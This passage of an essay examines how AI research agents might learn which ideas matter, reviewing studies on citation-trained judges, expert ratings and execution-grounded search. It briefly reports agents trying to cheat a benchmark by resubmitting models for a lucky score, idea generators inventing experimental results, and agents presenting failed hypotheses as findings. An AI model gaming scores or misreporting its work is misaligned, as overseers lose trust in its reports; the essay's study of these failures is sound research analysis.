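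They sampled about 100,000 papers from 2010 to 2024 and divided each paper's citations, counted on 10 March 2026, by its age in years. They used this rate to sort the papers into five classes, from very low (about 0.3 citations a year or fewer) to very high (40 or more). Their reward model predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and was within one class 90.6% of the time.

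Kale and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the ideas in published papers, then trained it on the reward model's predictions. Using the reward model to grade the finished generator would have been circular, since the generator had been trained to score well on it. As a precaution, they trained the reward model and the generator on separate halves of the data, so that the reward model could not have memorized the papers the generator was learning from. They also compared each new idea with a real idea for the same goal, and weighted the result by the real paper's citation class.

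By this measure, the share of ideas judged to have impact was 30.66% for the original model, 26.61% after imitation and 51.66% after reinforcement learning. Imitation probably lowered the score because the sample was chosen to include about as many ideas from ignored papers as from popular ones.

This is a better test than having the reward model score the agent it was used to train, but it is still partly circular. Only the real idea has a citation record, so the result depends on a judgement about how the new idea would have fared.

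### Checking ideas against later papers

Another way to test an idea generator is to show it only old literature and see whether its ideas resemble papers that appeared afterwards. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, did this with 200 ideas on ten AI topics. Half came from a system that could look up papers from before June 2023, and half from the same language model given only the name of a topic. A program then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches to each idea. Each matching paper received the score

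*0.6 × scaled citations + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference*

where scaled citations run from 0 for the least-cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most-cited. The idea received the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

The system with access to papers had an average HindSight score of 0.297, against 0.119 for the other. A language model graded the same ideas almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten. Among ideas from the system with access to papers, HindSight scores had a correlation of −0.29 with the language model's novelty ratings. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

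That may be true, but the scoring would tend to produce a negative correlation anyway. An idea earns points only if it resembles something that other people later published, and an unusual idea is less likely to do so. Jiang concedes this conformity bias, a tendency to favour ideas close to what the research community was already going to do, and accepts it as a consequence of measuring whether an idea anticipates real trends. He also concedes that an idea with a score of zero may be good, since researchers may not have pursued it within 30 months. Werbos's 1974 proposal for training neural networks, for example, would have scored zero on such a test.

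The scores also depend less on citations than one would expect from the formula. If the most-cited paper in the collection had 10,000 citations, a paper with 100 would get about 0.006 for its citations and 0.4 for appearing at a leading conference. The median score for the better system was 0.403, so a typical successful idea probably matched an ordinary paper at a good conference. Church and colleagues found that venues were poor predictors of citations for language processing papers.

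### Other definitions of the right answer

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks models to predict facts about research that the public record later showed. Some questions list four papers from the same 2025 conference and ask which had the most citations by November 2025. Others ask which award a paper won, which anonymous paper a particular professor wrote, or how well a given model did on a leaderboard. The models being tested have no internet access and use a stored collection of older papers and results.

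Letting models search the stored collection with tools improved their citation forecasts by about ten points but hardly helped them predict awards. In one set of runs, the best of 11 models identified the award level of 33.6% of new papers, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four levels. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may under-represent work whose impact comes slowly. They excluded one conference because its papers were too recent for their citation counts to be informative, but the papers they kept were also less than a year old.

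The 500 tasks in *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) require decisions closer to those a researcher makes, such as choosing which of several directions would gain momentum or identifying the obstacle holding back a line of work. The researchers took the right answers mainly from papers published in the three to six months after a cutoff date, or during a conference's submission cycle, and human experts checked each task. Research agents tied their decisions to evidence more clearly than a simpler system that retrieved relevant papers and then answered. But they predicted what the field would do only modestly better than plain language models, and only on some kinds of task. Agents sometimes cited relevant papers and then drew the wrong conclusion from them.

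To keep the tasks fair, Tian and colleagues used only developments that a reader could have inferred from papers available before the cutoff. This is sensible for a test of forecasting, but it excludes ideas that nobody had reason to expect, so an agent trained on these tasks would learn to continue visible trends.

The developers of TastyBench, a small early-stage test, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months, and used this ranking as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at reproducing it from short descriptions of the papers' ideas. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the correct one only when the model could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section.

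These results look much worse than the judge's 82.7%, but the tasks differ in difficulty. The TastyBench papers were all on one subject and had at least 20 citations each, while the pairs in the judge's main test had widely different citation counts. Choosing among several promising ideas in one field is much closer to what a research agent would have to do.

### A paper that slept and a paper that failed

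Suppose two machine learning papers appeared in January 2016. The first received one citation a year for ten years, then 100 a year from 2026, when new chips made its method useful. The second received 100 a year for three years. Several groups then found that its method did no better than a well-tuned baseline, and it received 10 a year after that. At the end of 2025, the first paper had 10 citations and the second had 370.

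| Reward or test | The sleeper | The failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Loses the comparison | Wins the comparison |
| Kale and colleagues | 1 citation a year: low | 37 citations a year: high |
| Jiang | 0, if nothing similar appeared within 30 months | At least 0.4, if a similar paper appeared at a leading conference |
| Ye and colleagues | Wrong answer to "most cited" | Probably the right answer |
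| Tian and colleagues | A direction with no momentum | A direction gaining momentum |
| TastyBench | Excluded, with fewer than 20 citations | Near the top |

The table applies each method to these papers as if it had been in use at the time. All six methods favour the failure because none of them checks whether a result holds up.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect to receive, with no time limit. The sleeper ranks higher under this definition, because a paper that gains 100 citations a year will eventually overtake one that gains 10. With these numbers, it does so at the start of 2030. But the training labels have to use the citations counted so far, so the judge would earn a reward for choosing the paper that ranks lower under the definition.

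Using older papers reduces the problem but does not remove it. If both papers had appeared in January 2010 with the same pattern of citations, the sleeper would have woken in 2020 and had 610 citations by the end of 2025, against 430 for the failure. Kale and colleagues would put both in the high class, with about 38 and 27 citations a year. The gap of 180 is 29.5% of the larger count, just under the 30% threshold, so the other dataset would exclude the pair. Even six years after the sleeper woke, neither system's training data would favour it over the failure, though the second system's would if the sleeper's citations had grown slightly faster.

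A single misleading pair among 720,341 hardly matters. The harm from such pairs depends on whether late successes share features that a judge can detect. Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme sleeping beauties received most of their citations from other disciplines. If such papers look unusual when they appear, a judge trained before they are recognised could learn to rate similar proposals lower.

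### The case for learning from citations

Most papers are not sleeping beauties, and most research decisions do not depend on spotting one. An agent that avoids obviously unpromising ideas would save its developer a lot of computing time, even if it missed an important idea that, like backpropagation, was recognized late. The judge's gains on 2025 papers suggest that it learned something about ordinary papers that carries over to new ones. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not capture delayed impact, and suggest that modelling how citations change over time could help.

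Test scores could still lead the developer to choose the wrong judge, because late successes are too rare to affect the scores much. If the order of 3% of the test pairs will eventually reverse, a judge that correctly predicted every paper's final importance would score 97% today. A judge that perfectly predicted present citation counts would score 100%, even though it got every late reversal wrong.

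The developer could correct some of this with a longer citation window. Citation records go back decades, so the developer could train a judge to predict which papers from 2005 had the most citations by 2020, or which received the most between their tenth and fifteenth years. The developer could also include extra examples of papers that started slowly. This requires yearly citation counts but no new experiments. Comparing judges trained on two-year and fifteen-year outcomes would show whether the signs of early and late success differ.

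A model trained this way would learn from an earlier period, when the field was smaller, and would still miss papers that have yet to be recognized. A more serious problem is that a language model's training data may already include what happened to the old papers.

### Judges that already know the outcome

Hindsight leakage occurs when a forecasting system has access to information from after the forecast date. Tong and colleagues give an example in which the judge compares two physics papers from November 2010. One introduced N-subjettiness, a method for identifying certain particles. The judge picks that paper partly because the method "has become a standard tool in jet substructure analysis", which nobody could have known from the abstract in 2010.

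The judge could use the same shortcut on many of the training pairs, because the papers were published before the release of its underlying language model. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from recognising a good idea or remembering a famous one. Only the ability to recognise good ideas helps in scoring new proposals, since they have no reputation yet.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 194 pairs of papers that appeared between September and December 2025, after the underlying model was released. The judge scored 81.4%, compared with 69.6% for the untrained model. Leaked knowledge therefore cannot explain the gain on these papers, but they were less than a year old when their citations were counted.

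This makes the longer window hard to test. A developer who wants to check fairly whether a judge can predict success after ten years needs papers that are new to the model and ten years of citations to them. For a model released in 2025, those records will be complete in about 2035. The alternative is to train a language model only on text from before, say, 2010, and ask it to judge papers from that year. That model would have far less text to learn from, so it would probably be a weaker judge.

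Separating past from future is easy to get wrong even over short periods. The language model that produced the ideas for HindSight had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, but the test treated everything after June 2023 as the future. Jiang describes the six months between the dates as a safety margin, but the overlap makes the test less safe, because the model may have read papers from the period it was supposed to predict. One of his examples of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generation that appeared in August 2023. The model may have thought of the idea independently, but the test cannot rule out that it remembered the paper.

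The same model produced both halves of the 200 ideas, so leakage alone does not explain why one system did better. Leakage could still have raised both systems' scores. Looking up old papers may also have helped the model recall later papers that built on them.

Switching off the internet removes only some of the risk. Ye and colleagues disconnect their models and set the cutoff at January 2025 for most of them, but at one point they describe giving models the citation counts of older papers as of October 2025. Models could learn from those counts which topics had become popular during the year they were supposed to forecast. An appendix describes the stored evidence as a snapshot from the cutoff date, so the models may not have had this advantage.

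### Learning to write what researchers cite

A generator can raise its reward by finding better ideas or by describing them in ways that the judge associates with citations. The judge's explanations show that it uses both the quality of an idea and these associations. In one comparison, it correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would have more citations than a paper on extracting information from text, and gave "brand power" as one of its reasons. A famous brand is a reasonable basis for predicting citations, but it does not show whether an idea is good, and an unknown agent cannot honestly claim one for its proposal.

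Another concern is that the generator invents results. The judge learns from abstracts of completed work, which usually report what an experiment found, but the generator writes abstracts for work that nobody has done. In an example that Tong and colleagues print, the generated abstract proposes a way to make a model explore unlikely answers during training, then reports that the method preserves accuracy while finding more correct answers. The untrained model also invented results, so citation training did not create the problem. But nothing in the reward discourages it, and the reward could encourage it if the judge associates strong results with citations.

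All three models that compared these two proposals preferred the trained generator's version. It was "better-branded" according to one model, and would be easier for researchers to adopt according to another. Ease of adoption is an advantage, and it helped the attention mechanism spread quickly after 2014. The example does not show which of these qualities the generator had learned to produce, or whether the method would work.

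If many agents learned from citations, their preferences could affect the citations that later agents learn from. Ye and colleagues point to studies suggesting that language models reproduce existing citation patterns and sometimes amplify them. If agents favour a popular topic and write a thousand more papers about it, those papers will mostly cite each other and earlier work on the topic. The next set of training labels will then make the topic look even more important, whether or not its methods have improved.

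A developer can remove some of these incentives by rewriting every idea in the same plain format, without results or product names, before the judge sees it. The extraction step used by Kale and colleagues does part of this. Rewriting would make a clever title or an invented result less useful to the generator, but the judge could still favour fashionable topics, because the topic is part of the idea.

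## Can research agents learn which ideas matter without waiting years?

The evidence so far suggests that research agents can partly learn which ideas matter without waiting years. An agent can learn from experiments within hours when somebody has already decided what to measure. Expert ratings also come quickly, but experts often disagree, and several who heard about backpropagation in the 1970s misjudged it. An agent might also practise on small decisions with quick results to get better at choosing whole research directions, though nobody seems to have shown that this works.

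### How far do experts agree?

A judge trained on citations learns what researchers in general noticed. A developer could instead ask a few experienced people which ideas they think are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton did this for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from one to five, with four researchers per question, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

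Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only scores revised after the discussions in which the first researcher was strongly confident, and to around 80% when they also required that researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points. Their test consists of 92 pairs that passed these filters. They estimate that experts would pick the labelled answer 77% of the time.

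The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, picked the correct proposal 60% of the time, and the other 18 had scores consistent with guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent longer reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time, which is harder to explain by luck. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but this test used only 18 pairs.

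Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work, both of which talking can fix. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and only an experiment could settle those. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which experiments would not resolve.

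In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each person to allow for differences in taste. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas. On new pairs of ideas, the two reward models matched their own researchers' preferences 77% and 80% of the time. Reward models trained on the other researcher's ratings matched about 75% of the time, and those trained on language models' ratings matched between 46% and 67%. The two researchers apparently shared most of the taste that this method could learn. The language models seemed to share much less of it, but their reward models also received different inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

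Gu and colleagues then trained a small language model to write ideas that one person's reward model scored highly. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring, to keep persuasive wording from raising the scores. One of the two researchers preferred the trained model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. If both had chosen by coin toss, the combined result would be at least this good about 8% of the time.

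Most of the improvement may have come from the reward's penalties for faults such as invented gaps in the literature and unworkable plans, rather than from personal taste. A language model preferred the full system in 51 of 76 comparisons with a version trained without the taste reward, and in 69 of 76 with a version trained without the penalties. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying them out, which nobody did.

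### Would experts in 1975 or 1997 have given the right labels?

Most of the experts known to have heard about backpropagation in the early 1970s would have rated it low, going by Werbos's account of Minsky, Grossberg and his Harvard committee. A reward model trained on Minsky's ratings would have taught an agent to avoid such proposals, and the better it predicted his ratings, the more strongly it would have discouraged them. One trained on Werbos's ratings would have favoured backpropagation, but nobody in 1975 had much reason to choose a doctoral student as the expert.

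Discussions like those in *TASTE* might have helped a little, since Kanal, who lost Werbos's thesis among his papers, would at least have had to read it. But the main doubt was about local minima, and only experiments could settle it. Two experts could have discussed it at length without changing their expectations.

Filtering for confident scores could have made things worse. It would have either removed backpropagation from the training data because people were unsure about it, or kept it with a confident low score. Baig and colleagues have a good reason to filter, since a test needs answers that experts can agree on. But a developer who trained an agent only on such pairs would leave out many ideas that informed people dispute, such as backpropagation in 1982.

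There is much less evidence of what experts thought of the LSTM in 1997, though it did eventually pass peer review, so at least some thought well of it. An expert could reasonably have scored it high for its results on artificial tasks, or low because it had no results on speech or handwriting. To predict its contest wins in 2009, the expert would also have had to predict the forget gate and CTC.

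Experts would probably have rated attention correctly in 2014, because they could see that it gained nine points on an accepted translation test. But a developer who has that result hardly needs expert opinions. Those opinions would be most useful when nobody has run the experiment, and in 1975 experts were wrong in that situation.

### What happens when people try the ideas?

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Experts had already scored the ideas, 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human researchers. Each idea was randomly assigned to one of 43 researchers, who did not know its source and spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Reviewers who also did not know the source then scored the finished projects out of ten.

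| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall score | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall score | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The AI ideas began with a clear lead but ended slightly behind. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant. In most cases, scores before the work correlated only weakly with scores after it, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to excite reviewers less once finished.

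Part of the explanation is that the early reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that otherwise there might be no paper. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs that hardly any early reviewers had mentioned. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

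All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so current systems may do better. The danger for training remains, because an agent rewarded with the early scores would have learned to write proposals like those whose scores later fell the most.

### Rewarding ideas by running them

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, removed the human judges. In their system, a language model turns an idea written in ordinary language into changes to existing code, and the system runs the result on GPUs and returns a score. One task was to improve how a small model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, and the other was to speed up the training of a small language model.

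They first used the scores to guide a search. In each round, a language model was given earlier ideas and their results, and proposed variations on the successful ones as well as entirely new ideas. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the task of training a language model faster, the time fell from 35.9 minutes with the supplied starting code to 19.7, but human enthusiasts competing on that task had already reached 2.1 minutes.

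Si and colleagues also chose the winning ideas by their scores on the same problems they report, which exaggerates the gain somewhat, though a 21-point rise is too large for this to explain fully. But the mathematics model belongs to the Qwen2.5-Math family, in which Shao and colleagues got a similar rise from random rewards, so the recipe needs testing on other models. Si and colleagues did not test their best ideas on other data or at larger scale, where results from small tests may not hold.

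Training a model on the scores worked less well than searching with them. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose better ideas. On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best score in each round did not improve. On the other task, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple changes, which rose from 51 of 128 ideas at the start to 119 of 128 at the end.

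An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose a safe idea runs 90% of the time and scores 0.50 when it does, while a bold one runs only 30% of the time but scores 0.70. If failed runs score zero, the average rewards are 0.45 and 0.21, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the safe idea. A search that keeps its best result needs the bold idea to run only once, which has a 97% chance of happening in ten attempts. A developer who wants occasional breakthroughs therefore has to reward something other than the average. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear gain.

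Experiments would have judged backpropagation better than experts did, since the deciding tests were already feasible. But the starting code would have used neurons that switch on and off, because those were standard. Replacing them with smooth neurons would not have improved results on its own, and backpropagation would have failed without smooth neurons. An agent rewarded for each change separately would have dropped both. The Transformer poses the same problem because it also needed several changes at once.

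The LSTM's score in 1997 would have depended on whether the person who chose the task picked artificial sequences or recorded speech.

### Fixed targets and open questions

The choice of task matters just as much for newer agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the results.

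Each behaviour had three to five public tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)*

If a model went from 0.4 to 0.7, the share would be 0.3/0.6, or a half. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then give zero instead of their ordinary average of 0.33, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one of the tests. It also could not submit a model that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

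The agents reduced all ten behaviours, and their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for only one test, the results did not generalise. This suggests that using several tests is a simple way to guard against rewarding the wrong thing, provided that several good ones exist.

The agents also outperformed human researchers, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight safety researchers with relevant publications had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no detectable difference.

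The agents' search was fairly narrow. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter, an approach close to published work. Forcing the agents to be more original produced a method that did much better in simulated conversations about seeking power, but worse in those about flattery. Agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

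A month earlier, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had set a much less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for running the model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

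Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost every technical fault themselves, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

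Lack of feedback was only part of the problem. The agents' AI reviewers never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents needed to change direction, but they responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether these reviewers could have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated most of the failures, so these were not unique to Claude. The pattern also fits *AI for Auto-Research*, a wider survey of work up to June 2026, in which Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI does best on structured tasks that something outside the model can check, and much worse on those that call for novelty or scientific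 judgement.

| Work | What people fixed | What the agent chose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues (2026) | Starting code, data, time limit and score | Changes to the training method | Search beat the starting code |
| Chen and colleagues | Behaviour to reduce, tests and time limit | Training method and data | All ten behaviours became less common |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question and budget | Hypotheses, data, experiments and conclusions | Authors rejected both papers |

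People chose the question in all of these experiments, so none of them shows whether an agent can tell which problems deserve years of work. The persona and data-detection tasks were already too open-ended for mid-2026 agents.

### Does practice on small decisions help with large ones?

Some decisions that call for research taste can be checked much sooner than others. Tactical taste is judgement about the next step, such as which experiment would distinguish between two explanations or whether an odd result is worth pursuing. The researcher usually finds out within minutes or days whether the decision was right. Strategic taste is judgement about which problem or major direction to pursue, where the answer may take months or years. People tend to improve faster at tactical decisions because they get much more practice at them.

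If the two kinds of taste overlap enough, training an agent on thousands of quick experiments could also improve its strategic judgement. This is plausible, because an agent that learns how techniques behave, and how often promising results disappear, should be better at spotting a hopeless project. But the question and the measure of success are fixed before a quick experiment begins, and strategic decisions are largely about choosing those.

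The evidence for transfer is poor. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that reduced all ten bad behaviours and those whose two papers the authors rejected, but it did no better than chance might on the 92 pairs in *TASTE*. A model can evidently be good at quick, measurable research but bad at judging directions. Tactical training may still affect strategic taste, because nobody compared the model before and after such training.

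*Scientist World* and Anthropic's comparison of 129 research decisions both found improvement, but they measured short-term choices. A better test would train one copy of a model on quick experiments, leave another unchanged, and have both choose between research directions whose outcomes become known later. Baig and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to check whether new training methods improve judgement. That would give a first answer within days, but it would measure agreement with experts rather than eventual success.

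Chen and colleagues list a related problem for future work, which is to find short-term measures that take few resources to collect and reliably predict long-term outcomes that take many. They also propose training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. Such a model could save a lot of computing, but training it would still require results from completed long experiments.

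### Will slow recognition hold back automated research?

One argument that research agents can learn without waiting years is that much AI research improves something measurable. Chen and colleagues give an example close to commercial practice, in which nobody had to wait for the research community to recognise an idea. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best reached 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

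Most of that team works at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the audit used to measure success was also the target. OpenAI made a similar claim about its own work in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing the model's abilities and risks does not mention this. Such claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily check how much of the work the model did or who decided what it should work on.

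The opposing view is that measurable gains eventually run out and somebody has to choose a new direction. Recurrent translation systems were still improving in 2016, so an agent rewarded for each improvement would have had little reason to abandon them. But once somebody had built the Transformer, which dropped recurrence, less than a day of training was enough to show its value. That counts against the claim that it takes a decade to tell whether a new direction is good.

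Deep networks are a better example for pessimists, who think agents can't learn this without waiting years. In 1986, an agent could have run every feasible experiment and still not known that deep networks would transform image recognition. Rewarding it for quick gains in the 1990s might well have steered it towards support vector machines, which were performing strongly at the time.

The two sides disagree partly about how much of the work is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the share at leading AI companies. Suppose agents make all the measurable work ten times as fast and leave the open-ended work as slow as before. If open-ended work takes up 10% of the time today, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. If it takes up half, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could not more than double its speed. The calculation is too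 pessimistic because it assumes that agents give no help with open-ended work, when they can run the experiments it calls for.

Slow recognition therefore seems unlikely to stop measurable research from speeding up greatly over the next few years, but it could change which research gets faster. Chen and colleagues worry about this for their own subject. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI system works for days, so each attempt to fix it would take far longer than 30 minutes to test. Safety could then improve more slowly than ability, where quick feedback is easier to get.
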